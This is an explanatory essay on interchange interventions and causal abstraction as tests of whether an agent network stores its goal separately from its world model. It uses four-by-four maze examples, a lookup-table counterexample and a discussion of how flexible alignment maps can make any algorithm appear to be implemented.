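# Interchange interventions on unseen combinations of goal and environment

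## What does it mean to swap an agent's goal and keep its world model?

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value that part takes on another input, and observes the output. This is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what algorithm a trained network carries out. On an agent, a system that chooses actions, the intervention can test whether the network stores its goal separately from its knowledge of its surroundings. The researcher copies whatever seems to hold the goal from one run into another and checks whether the agent now pursues the new goal in the old surroundings. The result depends a good deal on which goals and surroundings the researcher pairs.

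### The hypothesis about the agent

The agent in this section receives a goal g and an environment e and returns an action. In a maze, for example, g is the object to fetch, and e is the layout of walls and objects and the agent's position. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent similarly, as a function from a goal and the history so far to the next action. A combination, (g, e), is one goal paired with one environment.

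The definition leaves the agent's insides open. Two agents could return the same action on every combination and arrive at it quite differently. One works out where everything is and then plans a route to whatever the goal names. The other holds a long table with a row for every combination and an action at the end of each row. The hypothesis that a network resembles the planner rather than the table fits on one line:

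G = g,  W = w(e),  action = plan(G, W)

The variable G holds the agent's goal, and W holds its world model, which the function w computes from the environment alone. The planner receives only G and W. Researchers call a simple causal diagram like this a high-level model. It has no arrow from the goal to W or from the environment to G, and these missing arrows make up most of its content. Changing the goal should therefore leave the agent's model of the maze unchanged.

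"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state of the environment to the next. They proved that an agent which reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals, with a bounded rate of failure, must contain such an approximation, in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct it from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't establish the world-model half of the diagram, because it leaves open how the agent uses this knowledge, or whether it plans with it at all, as Richens and colleagues point out. A lookup table with good enough entries would also satisfy the theorem, so distinguishing it from a planner requires examining the agent's internals.

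### Copying one part of an internal state

The test is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple diagram correctly summarizes a complicated system. The diagram and the system must produce the same outputs, and they must also respond in the same way when someone changes an intermediate value.

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis, drawn as a diagram, is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to their sum. On the input 1, 3, 5, the diagram has an intermediate sum of 4 and an output of 9. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. If the intermediate sum is forced to 9 on the input 1, 3, 5, the diagram's output becomes 14. A researcher who suspects that a certain hidden unit holds the intermediate sum can copy that unit's value from the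 network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 3, 5. If the network then returns 14, the hypothesis gains some support. Neither input produces 14 on its own, so this experiment is more demanding than checking the network's ordinary answers. If the network's output matches the diagram's for all pairs of inputs, the diagram is a causal abstraction of the network.

The input on which the network runs is the base, and the input that supplies the copied value is the source. For an agent's goal the procedure goes like this:

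1. Run the network on the base (g₁, e₁) and record its internal state h₁ at some chosen layer.
2. Run it on the source (g₂, e₂) and record h₂ at the same layer.
3. Apply a function φ to both states, which re-describes each as three parts: one for G, one for W, and a remainder.
4. Take the description of h₁, replace its goal part with the goal part of h₂, and convert the result back into an ordinary internal state with the inverse of φ.
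5. Let the base run continue from the altered state, and compare the action with plan(g₂, w(e₁)).

The function φ is called the alignment map, a term from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). It must be invertible so that step 4 can convert the description back into a network state. The description includes a remainder because a network's state usually contains activity that matches no variable in the diagram. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) reserves part of the description for activity that does not affect behaviour.

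The swap uses φ instead of copying neurons directly because single neurons often carry a blend of several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network with two hidden neurons computes whether two inputs are both true, answering "true" when its output exceeds zero. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden neuron mixes the two. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, true), and a researcher copies the first neuron, believing that it holds the first input. The answer should become "true", but the output is about −0.26, so the network still answers "false". If the researcher rotates the hidden pair back by 20 degrees before copying, each coordinate holds exactly one input, and the same swap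 gives about 0.08, which is "true". The network had the right structure in both cases, but the first swap used the wrong coordinates.

Most researchers restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps because they assume that networks encode information linearly. Even if they don't, φ needs some restriction, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network counts as implementing any algorithm when φ is unrestricted.

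### One swap in a maze

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with corridors leading left, right and straight ahead. In maze 1, the key is to the left, the ball is to the right, and the corridor ahead is empty. In maze 2, the key is to the right, the ball is straight ahead, and the left corridor is empty. The agent's goal is to reach the key in the base run, which takes place in maze 1, and the ball in the source run, which takes place in maze 2.

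| | Goal | Environment | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | key | maze 1 | left |
| Source | ball | maze 2 | ahead |
| Resulting combination | ball | maze 1 | right (predicted) |

After the swap, the agent should act on the source's goal in the base's environment. If it turns right, it has passed. If it still turns left, the copied part made no difference, and the goal, or enough of it to determine the action, is somewhere else in the network. If it goes straight ahead, the copied part contained more than the goal. It may have included the position of the ball in maze 2, or the finished decision to go ahead.

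The layout of the mazes matters to this diagnosis because, if the ball were also to the right in maze 2, a network that had copied only a finished decision would turn right too and pass. The prediction plan(g₂, w(e₁)) does not depend on e₂, so a fair test has to vary e₂ and check that the agent's action stays the same.

A change in behaviour is weak evidence that an agent's goal has been swapped unless the change goes in the predicted direction. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, replaced a robot policy's representation of the near future with one from a run that had a different target. The joint commands changed by an average of 0.030 radians, but the swap did not clearly give the robot the other goal. The commanded movement shifted only 0.56 millimetres towards favouring the new target over the old one, and the 95% interval included zero.

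### Scoring the swaps and learning the map

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers usually measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. For the goal swap, IIA is the share of base and source pairs for which the altered run ends in the action plan(g₂, w(e₁)).

IIA is a proportion of input pairs, and definitions differ on which pairs to include. Geiger, Wu and colleagues average over all possible pairs of base and source inputs, weighting them equally. An agent with ten goals and a thousand environments has 10,000 inputs and so 100 million such pairs, which is a lot of runs for a large network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the score relative to a probability distribution over interventions and let the researcher choose the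 distribution. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does sums, takes the proportion over a chosen dataset of input pairs. An IIA of 95% therefore depends on the network, the diagram, the alignment map and the set of pairs, and the same network with the same map may well score differently on another set.

Researchers seldom know φ in advance, so they also use the pairs to find it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. The researcher picks a layer, decides how many dimensions each part of the description will have, and freezes both the network and the high-level model. Each training example consists of a base, a source and the output that the high-level model predicts for the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts only φ to bring the network's output after each swap closer to the predicted one. In their main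 experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects stood in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. The high-level model had one variable for each pair of objects. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% on its training swaps, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%. Later work, including Grant's, scores the finished map on swaps not used in training.

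Some choices of pairs would give DAS almost no information about goals. If base and source always share an environment (e₁ = e₂), a map that assigns the entire internal state to the "goal part" scores perfectly, because copying everything reproduces the source run, which already ends in the right action. If base and source always share a goal, a map that copies nothing does equally well. And if they are the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note. The pairs must include swaps in which goal and environment both differ in order to separate G from W. A high score isn't conclusive even with well-chosen pairs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps that scored well by linking two directions in a network's internal space that have no causal connection in its normal operation.

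### What the split would be good for

If the diagram is right, finding G is enough to tell what the agent is pursuing before it acts, and overwriting G changes what it does next in a predictable way. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) bases an AI safety proposal on this. The proposal is to find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to reach a target, find the AI's own concept of what people want from it, and make that concept the search's target. This assumes that the search is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery works for whatever target it is given.

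Commenters on the post doubted that assumption. One pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose search relies on rules of thumb that are good only for winning. Those rules and its tables of endgame positions would be no use for another goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. Similarly, plan in the diagram may contain separate machinery for each goal it was trained on. Swaps among those goals might still succeed, but plan would have no machinery for a goal outside the training set. So a successful swap supports a prediction about new behaviour only as far as the tested combinations resemble the new one.

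The test also needs source runs with a different goal, but some agents have no goal input. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a network of about five million parameters trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with rewards for a fixed list of achievements. Any goal such an agent has is in its weights, so g is the same in every run and no run has a different goal to copy. The author tried to decode likely goals from the network's internal activity, but this worked no better than decoding them from the raw game observations. The author then tried transplanting weights from retrained copies.

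Language-model agents are easier in this respect, since the prompt can state any goal. Researchers may still have to decide how to separate g from e. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids. The goal was one square on the same text map that showed the walls. To swap goals in this setup, a researcher has to decide that moving the goal square changes g and that moving a wall changes e.

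Suppose the agent takes a goal as input, and g and e are cleanly separated. In training it fetched the key only in maze 1 and the ball only in maze 2, and it handles both of these seen combinations well. The swap from the table asks it to fetch the ball in maze 1. That combination is unseen, meaning that it never occurred in training, although the ball and maze 1 are each familiar. A researcher could leave such swaps out because training never settled what the agent should do there. Or a researcher could require them, since a goal that is really separate from the world model ought to work in any maze the agent knows. Which combinations should a researcher use for the base, the source and the result of the swap before concluding that a network has a separate goal?

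## How can a split pass on the training combinations and fail on the others?

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions a researcher should evaluate. The choice matters a good deal for goal swaps because the agent was trained on only some combinations of goal and environment. A network can pass every swap that results in a combination from its training and do no better than guessing on the rest. An invented example with four goals and four environments shows how, and its numbers follow from the definitions alone.

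Suppose the agent's goal is now one of four objects: a key, a ball, a cup or a lamp. There are also four mazes. In each one the agent starts at a crossroads and can go left, right, ahead or back, and each corridor leads to one of the objects. In maze 1 the key is to the left, the ball to the right, the lamp ahead and the cup behind. The other mazes have other arrangements. Training covers each object in only two mazes:

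| | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 | Maze 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | seen | seen | – | – |
| Ball | – | seen | seen | – |
| Cup | – | – | seen | seen |
| Lamp | seen | – | – | seen |

After training, the agent makes the right move on all eight combinations it has seen. The other eight of the sixteen are unseen, although every object and maze in them appeared in training.

### Four kinds of swap

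| Kind of swap | Base | Source | Resulting combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen result | key, maze 1 | lamp, maze 4 | lamp, maze 1 (seen) |
| Unseen result | key, maze 1 | ball, maze 2 | ball, maze 1 (unseen) |
| Unseen input | key, maze 1 | lamp, maze 2 | lamp, maze 1 (seen) |
| New goal or environment | key, maze 5 | ball, maze 2 | ball, maze 5 (new maze) |

In the top two rows, base and source both come from training. The swap with an unseen input starts from a run the agent never practised, the lamp in maze 2, so it also tests whether the agent takes in its goal correctly in an unfamiliar pairing, even though the result here is a seen combination. With a fifth maze, the agent has to model a layout it has never seen, so a failure may be unrelated to how it stores its goal.

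Swaps with an unseen result are easy to overlook because their inputs are ordinary training examples. Studies of generalization normally have to build a new input to get a new combination. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that trains with varying friction at a fixed gravity of 1, and with varying gravity at a fixed friction of 1. Setting both to 0.5 gives a new combination of familiar values, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. A friction of 0.2, below anything in training, would be extrapolation. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to goals by testing whether the agent can reach a goal from a starting state when no training trajectory contained both. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) also tests agents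 on new combinations of familiar states and goals. An interchange intervention can produce a new combination without a new input. For example, if the agent has fetched the key in maze 1 and the ball in maze 2 many times, swapping the goal from the second case into the first produces the ball in maze 1.

Holding out some swaps for a final test doesn't solve the problem, because they may be new to the alignment map but not to the network. Geiger and colleagues reported IIA both on the examples from which they learned their maps and on new ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a private test set for one task, with names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Such swaps are new to the map, but a researcher needs a record of the network's training to tell whether the network had already met the resulting combinations. The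 survey notes that when a random seed generates each environment, it is hard to say which combinations are truly new.

### Counting the swaps

The eight seen inputs form 64 ordered pairs of base and source, including those in which the two are the same. If the base is the key in maze 1, every result is also in maze 1, where training covered only the key and the lamp. Two of the eight sources have the key as their goal and two have the lamp, so four swaps have a seen result. The other four sources have the ball or the cup as their goal, so those swaps have an unseen result. Every base gives the same split, which makes 32 seen results and 32 unseen ones.

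Many of the results on seen combinations are very weak evidence, because a swap cannot separate G from W when the base and source share a goal or an environment. They share a goal in 16 of the 32 swaps and an environment in another 8, so only 8 swaps change both.

The unseen results don't have this weakness. If the base and source share a goal, the swap reproduces the base's combination, and if they share a maze, it reproduces the source's. Both combinations are seen, so a swap can have an unseen result only when goal and maze both differ. Of the 64 swaps, 40 meet that condition, and 32 of those have unseen results. A researcher who leaves out the unseen results, perhaps to be fair to the agent, therefore discards four-fifths of the swaps that can separate G from W.

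Leaving out the unseen combinations also narrows what the test measures. Mueller and colleagues write that the choice of counterfactual input, their term for the source, largely defines the task. In maze 1, a seen-only test involves only the key and the lamp, so an agent that could tell only those two goals apart there would pass.

### A planner and a lookup table

Two agents behave identically on the training combinations. One is a planner that fits the diagram, and it passes all 64 swaps.

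The other is a table agent. Its internal state is a number from 1 to 16. For each seen combination it has one number and one stored move:

| Number | Combination | Number | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key, maze 1 | 5 | cup, maze 3 |
| 2 | key, maze 2 | 6 | cup, maze 4 |
| 3 | ball, maze 2 | 7 | lamp, maze 4 |
| 4 | ball, maze 3 | 8 | lamp, maze 1 |

Numbers 9 to 16 are idle states with no stored move, and unseen combinations have no stored move either. In both cases, the agent picks one of the four moves at random, and one of the four is correct. The agent has no planner and no map of any maze, and the number 7 has no apparent separate parts for "lamp" and "maze 4".

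An alignment map can nevertheless supply such parts. Let φ re-describe the number 1 as (key, maze 1), 7 as (lamp, maze 4), 8 as (lamp, maze 1), and so on, and let it assign the eight idle numbers to the eight unseen combinations in any order. Each number then corresponds to exactly one pair of coordinates, so φ is invertible, as the test requires. Now swap the goal from the lamp in maze 4 into the key in maze 1:

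1. The base state is 1, which φ describes as (key, maze 1). The source state is 7, or (lamp, maze 4).
2. Replacing the base's goal coordinate gives (lamp, maze 1).
3. The inverse of φ turns this into the number 8.
4. The agent looks up its stored move for 8 and goes ahead, which is correct.

Every swap that results in a seen combination works like this, because it produces a number with a stored move. If the source is the ball in maze 2, the new coordinates are (ball, maze 1). The inverse of φ maps these to an idle number, so the agent guesses.

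| | Planner | Table agent (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 swaps with seen results | 100% | 100% |
| 32 swaps with unseen results | 100% | 25% |
| All 64 swaps | 100% | 62.5% |

The seen results alone can't distinguish a lookup table from an agent with a separate goal. They don't even determine the map, since all 40,320 ways to assign the idle numbers to the unseen combinations score 100% on the seen results. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models that predict the effects of actions. Models that agree on everything in training may disagree on new combinations of familiar parts. Under some mathematical conditions the seen combinations determine the rest, but a high IIA doesn't establish that those conditions hold.

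Restricting φ, for example to rotations, does not remove the need for unseen results. With the numbered codes, φ is itself a lookup table, and a researcher who allows only rotations would probably never find it. But a variant of the table agent could hold two labels side by side in its internal state, one for the object and one for the maze, and then look up the pair. The researcher could copy the object label directly, and the scores would be the same, at 100% on seen results and 25% on unseen ones. The goal has its own place in this variant's internal state, but the agent has no way to use it in a maze where it hasn't practised that goal.

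The table agent's overall score of 62.5% is hard to interpret without the breakdown, because it averages perfect performance on seen combinations with guessing on unseen ones. Success on the seen half is not evidence that the agent can plan. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly successful or could be completely misleading. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found a similarly uneven average when they tried to isolate which language a city's inhabitants speak inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B. IIA on held-out swaps was 14.3%, but it was around 98% within groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. They had to discover those groups from the pattern of successful swaps. For goals and environments, the training record already shows which combinations were seen, so reporting the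 two scores separately takes no extra work.

The unseen score also needs careful interpretation, because the 32 swaps lead to only eight different combinations, four swaps to each. If the table agent chose a random move for each idle number and kept to it, its score would depend on eight guesses rather than 32. About 11% of such agents would get at least half of the unseen results right, and 1 in 65,536 would get all of them right.

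### One goal per environment

Suppose training covers only the diagonal of the grid: the key in maze 1, the ball in maze 2, the cup in maze 3 and the lamp in maze 4. The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs. Twelve of these change the goal, and all twelve result in unseen combinations. The other four pair an input with itself, so a test limited to seen combinations would be uninformative. The agent might not use its goal at all, since the maze alone determines the right move in training.

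Robot training can come close to this. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but withheld the instructions, so the policy had only what it could see. In three of LIBERO's four parts, each scene comes with a single task. The policy without instructions succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials on those parts, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for a policy with instructions. In the fourth part, several tasks share the same scene, and the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. A researcher who tested goal swaps only on seen combinations from the first three parts could hardly tell whether the instruction had any effect.

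Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory. With ℓ for the instruction, a for the action and v for what the robot sees,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that instruction and action share once the scene is known, and the right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If each scene has one task, the right side is zero, and the data cannot show the instruction's influence on the action. In the four-by-four example, each maze has two equally common goals, so the uncertainty is one bit, and an agent that ignored its goal would get at most half of the training combinations right (assuming the two objects are in different directions). Training on eight cells therefore forces the agent to use its goal, but the table agent shows that it can do so without planning.

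### What is the right answer on an unseen combination?

IIA compares the swapped run with the ideal plan, plan(g₂, w(e₁)), which for the ball in maze 1 is to turn right. Suppose the agent turns left after the swap, but also turns left in a natural run, where the researcher gives it the ball as its goal in maze 1. The swap has then reproduced what the agent does with that combination, so it seems odd to count the agent's mistake against the swap.

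Some researchers do use the network's own behaviour as the standard. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, studied models that rate restaurant reviews. They trained a second network, the proxy, to imitate the original model under swaps. For example, the researcher can copy the internal state for good food from another review into the proxy as it processes a first review. The proxy's output should then match the rating the original model gives, right or wrong, to a version of the first review that praises the food. Mueller and colleagues use separate metrics for the two standards when they evaluate circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. One metric rewards good performance on the task, and the other measures how closely the circuit's behaviour resembles that of the full model.

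The choice depends on whether the hypothesis includes competent planning. Under "action = plan(G, W)", goal and environment affect the action only through two separate variables, and the function combining them is a competent planner. Comparing the swapped run with the ideal plan tests both claims together. A weaker hypothesis, action = f(G, W), leaves the function unspecified. The prediction for a swap is then f(g₂, w(e₁)), which is what the agent does in a natural run on the resulting combination. Comparing the swapped run with that natural run tests the separation of goal and environment without testing competence.

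The weaker test is too easy, though it looks fairer. Suppose the table agent that holds its two labels side by side always turns left when the table has no entry. Copying the ball label into maze 1 puts the agent in the same state as a natural run on the ball in maze 1, so it turns left both times. By this standard, the lookup table passes all 64 swaps. It does have a separate goal label, but nobody could use that label to redirect the agent in an unpractised maze.

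With both standards, a researcher can sort each result on an unseen combination into one of four outcomes. The last column gives the expected shares for the table agent that guesses independently each time. A planner's results would always fall in the top row.

| Natural run | Swapped run | What it suggests | Guessing table agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A separate goal that the agent can use here | 1/16 |
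| Right | Wrong | The agent is competent, but the proposed split is wrong or the swap disrupted it | 3/16 |
| Wrong | Right | The agent fails to set its own goal correctly, or the map supplied the answer | 3/16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | The agent lacks competence; the split remains uncertain | 9/16 |

When both runs are right, the agent can do the task and the copied part seems to control it. A single case is weak evidence because the agent has only four moves to choose from, so the result has to hold across several unseen combinations and several sources.

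A correct natural run followed by an incorrect swapped run is the clearest evidence against the proposed split. The agent can fetch the ball in maze 1, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the failure. The map may have picked out the wrong part of the internal state, or the agent may store goal and maze in a form that no swap can separate. The intervention may also have produced an off-manifold state, one unlike any in the network's natural runs, and so broken a computation that normally works.

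It's stranger when the natural run is wrong and the swapped run is right. One explanation is that the agent has a good planner but sets G incorrectly. When its goal in maze 1 is the ball, it might set G to the key out of habit. The swap fixes this by replacing G with the value the agent set correctly in maze 2. In this case the agent stores the goal separately, but the environment affects which goal it stores, so the diagram is missing an arrow from the environment to G. A swap with an unseen input can check this. If the researcher copies the goal part from the failed run into maze 3 and the agent there goes for the key, the failed run had stored the wrong goal.

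The less flattering explanation is that the split passes because of the alignment map rather than the agent. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. With flexible non-linear maps, they got 100% IIA even from randomly initialised models, which could not do the task at all. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which they took as a sign that the map may have learned the task itself. A swapped run that beats the natural run is therefore a reason to suspect the map before concluding that the agent has a hidden ability.

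If both runs are wrong, it helps to check which wrong moves the agent made, since natural errors on unseen combinations can be quite systematic. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three robot policies feasible instructions that the policies had seldom or never practised in the given scene. The best policy, π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's old task in 60.9%. Some tasks involved objects absent from the policies' fine-tuning, so these figures mix unseen combinations with new goals. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) likewise found that three policies still went to the place of the scene's original task when only the instruction changed.

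An agent with that habit would turn left for the key in maze 1 whatever its goal. It would turn left in the natural run with the ball as its goal, and left again after the swap. The two runs would agree even if the swap had done nothing, so their agreement is no evidence for a separate goal. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also describes an error that would be more revealing, in which some policies reach for the place where the requested object was during training. Suppose the ball was ahead in maze 2 and the agent goes ahead for it in maze 1 as well. If the swapped run also goes ahead, the swap has at least changed something, but the copied part may only have contained the finished move from maze 2. If the agent still goes ahead when the source is the ball in maze 3, where the ball lies in another direction, the swap has reproduced the agent's mistaken idea of where balls are. That would be some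 evidence for the split, though not for a world model that the agent uses.

Researchers often filter the inputs to keep the model's incompetence from affecting the test. Li and colleagues keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, to avoid confusing a failed interpretation with a failed task. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally do well on both the original and the counterfactual inputs. Neither filter covers the combination that the intervention creates, because it is not an input to either run. The table agent answers all eight of its inputs correctly, so it passes both filters, but its expected score is still 62.5%.

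Extending the filter would take only eight more natural runs, or a few repeats of each if the agent sometimes guesses. The researcher would then know on which unseen combinations a failed swap is evidence against the split. But if the agent fails in all eight runs, there are no unseen results to score. The only evidence that it has a separate goal then comes from the seen combinations, where the table agent also scores 100%.

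## Does testing on more inputs stop the criterion from being trivial?

Testing on more swaps, including those with unseen results, exposes the table agent but doesn't stop the criterion from being trivial in general. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, and the researcher can choose it after seeing the swaps, then for almost any network some map passes all of them, however many there are. A new combination adds evidence only if the agent fails on it in a natural run, or if the researcher fixed the map before testing.

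### Which interventions have to match

Sutter and colleagues distinguish a strong definition of abstraction from a weaker, input-restricted one. The strong definition allows every intervention on the high-level model. Suppose the goal part of an agent's internal description consists of two numbers, which are (0.3, 0.7) when the goal is the key and (0.9, 0.1) when it is the ball. Under the strong definition, every other pair, even (40, −7), must also stand for some goal, and the agent must act on that goal when a researcher sets the numbers to that pair. The input-restricted definition covers only values that the network produces on real inputs, or in runs that already contain a swap of such values. Researchers use this weaker definition in experiments because nobody can try every pair of numbers.

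Even the input-restricted definition includes swaps that produce unseen combinations. If the eight training inputs in the four-by-four example are the whole input space, all 64 swaps among them are input-restricted interventions, including the 32 with unseen results. A researcher who scores only the swaps with seen results is therefore testing a weaker condition than either definition requires.

The theory allows this because its basic definition depends on a set of interventions that the researcher supplies. Pîslar and colleagues, who point out this gap, give a good reason to prefer interchange interventions to arbitrary values. The source input and the high-level model together fix the meaning of a copied state, whereas nothing fixes the meaning of (40, −7). However, this doesn't help a researcher decide which interchange interventions to include.

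In the general account given by Lorenz and Tull (2026) in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, one model abstracts another relative to a given set of queries, such as particular interventions. They note that there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They also define a stricter kind, in which each component of the high-level model must have its own counterpart. In the maze example, one piece of the network would have to correspond to *w*, which builds the world model, and another to *plan*. They leave open how often real abstractions meet this requirement.

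### A map for any algorithm

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns the input-restricted definition. Given five assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network if the alignment map can be any invertible function on each layer. The assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
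3. At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

Texts and digital images satisfy the first assumption. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, and they found no two identical states across 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although this seems rare. The fifth means that the network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm for the same task. For an agent that always moves correctly, that includes a planner, a lookup table and any other procedure that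 returns the right moves.

The proof writes the algorithm's answers into the map. For a goal swap at a single layer, the construction goes like this:

1. List all the internal states that the network produces in natural runs. The inputs are countable, so the list is too.
2. Give each state a description in which every single number is unique to that state. The goal part for the ball in maze 2 then identifies the entire input, maze included, and so does every other part.
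3. Copy this goal part into the description of the key in maze 1. The result mixes numbers from two inputs, so it matches no natural run, and the researcher can let it stand for any unused internal state.
4. Work out the diagram's prediction, which is a right turn, and choose an unused state from which the network turns right. There are uncountably many, because a small enough change to a state that clearly leads to a right turn still leaves a right turn. Only countably many are taken.
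5. Define the inverse of the map so that it converts the mixed description into the chosen state, and do the same for every other swap.

The network contributes very little to this success. It only needs some states from which it turns right, some from which it turns left, and so on, while the map keeps track of which goal and maze are involved. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting, since the map relies on perfect information about the network and every swapped state.

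### More inputs only make the list longer

The construction does not depend on which combinations occurred in training. Adding the eight unseen combinations as inputs makes the list in step 1 longer and gives step 5 more swaps to cover, but the list is still countable.

The table agent's score of only 25% on unseen results doesn't contradict this. That agent had only 16 internal states, and the eight spare ones had no stored move, so no map could have done better. Suppose instead that its internal state is a real number, which it rounds to the nearest whole number before consulting the table, and that the stored move for number 5, the cup in maze 3, is a right turn. The researcher can let 5.1 stand for (ball, maze 1). After a swap with that result, the agent rounds 5.1 to 5 and turns right, as the diagram predicts. If each of the four moves appears somewhere in the table, seven more choices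 like this give the agent a perfect score on all 64 swaps, even though it is still a lookup table with eight entries.

A natural run, in which nothing is swapped, would expose this. If the agent's goal in maze 1 is the ball, it still has no stored move and has to guess. The fifth assumption therefore fails on the unseen combinations. The construction needs that assumption only for natural runs, so a researcher who ran only the 64 swaps would see no failures.

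Requiring the researcher to choose a map from the seen results alone would also expose it. To pick 5.1, the researcher has to know that the test will include the ball in maze 1 and that the correct answer there is to turn right. Without that knowledge, the researcher would have no reason to prefer 5.1 to 6.1 or 9, and would probably get most of the unseen results wrong.

### Networks that pass without being able to do the task

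The theorem shows that a contrived map exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: one that assigns whole neurons to variables, a linear one similar to a rotation, and a flexible non-linear one built from an invertible neural network. They trained each map on one set of swaps and scored it on another.

Their first task was hierarchical equality, which compares two pairs of objects, with each object given as a vector. Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS on the same task. With linear maps, IIA for the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which seems to show where the network stores the two comparisons. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The most flexible map also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50% because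 there are only two answers.

Their second task was indirect object identification, working out who receives something. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the right continuation is "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. Changing this variable should switch the answer to the other name in the base sentence. The researchers used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and intervened on half the dimensions of a middle layer. Flexible maps scored 100% on the untrained models of all four sizes. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters still could not do the task after full training, but flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with them, less accurately than with their untrained versions. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task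 around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer flexible map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before the model could do the task.

A third experiment is in some ways more damaging, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. Let a, b and c each record whether a pair of vectors is equal. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula internally and another to use the second. With the linear map, the correct algorithm scored about 100% in both networks, while the wrong one scored 75% in the first and 65% in the second. The flexible map nearly erased these differences and gave both algorithms perfect scores in the second network, so held-out swaps of the usual kind did not reveal the wrong algorithm.

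Flexible maps have limits in practice. In the hierarchical equality task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that stores an exact copy of the first vector. A flexible map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps. With 1,280,000 swaps, it never scored above 55%, even on the swaps used for training. The researchers think the map ran out of capacity, partly because the trained network places inputs with the same answer very close together. In its third layer, the smallest distance between two states was about 0.0003 if they shared an answer and 0.09 if they didn't. More swaps can therefore make a map of a given size fail, but they did little to lower the accuracy of the flexible maps in the other experiments, and a bigger map might have worked here too.

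### What counts as a held-out input

In the experiments with names, the training and test swaps shared no sentences, but they could share names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter Pythia with separate sets of names for training and testing. With random weights, the model no longer passed, even with a flexible map. The fully trained model still reached 100% with a flexible map and did reasonably well with a linear one. The paper's main text mentions only the random network's low score, but the contrast between the two networks is more informative, because both had scored perfectly on the original split even though only the trained one can do the task.

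The experiment was small, with one task and one size of model, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests how the contrived maps had succeeded. In the random model, the map seems to have depended on the particular names it was trained on, so it didn't carry over to new ones. In the trained model, the variable for who gives and who receives apparently takes much the same form whoever the people are.

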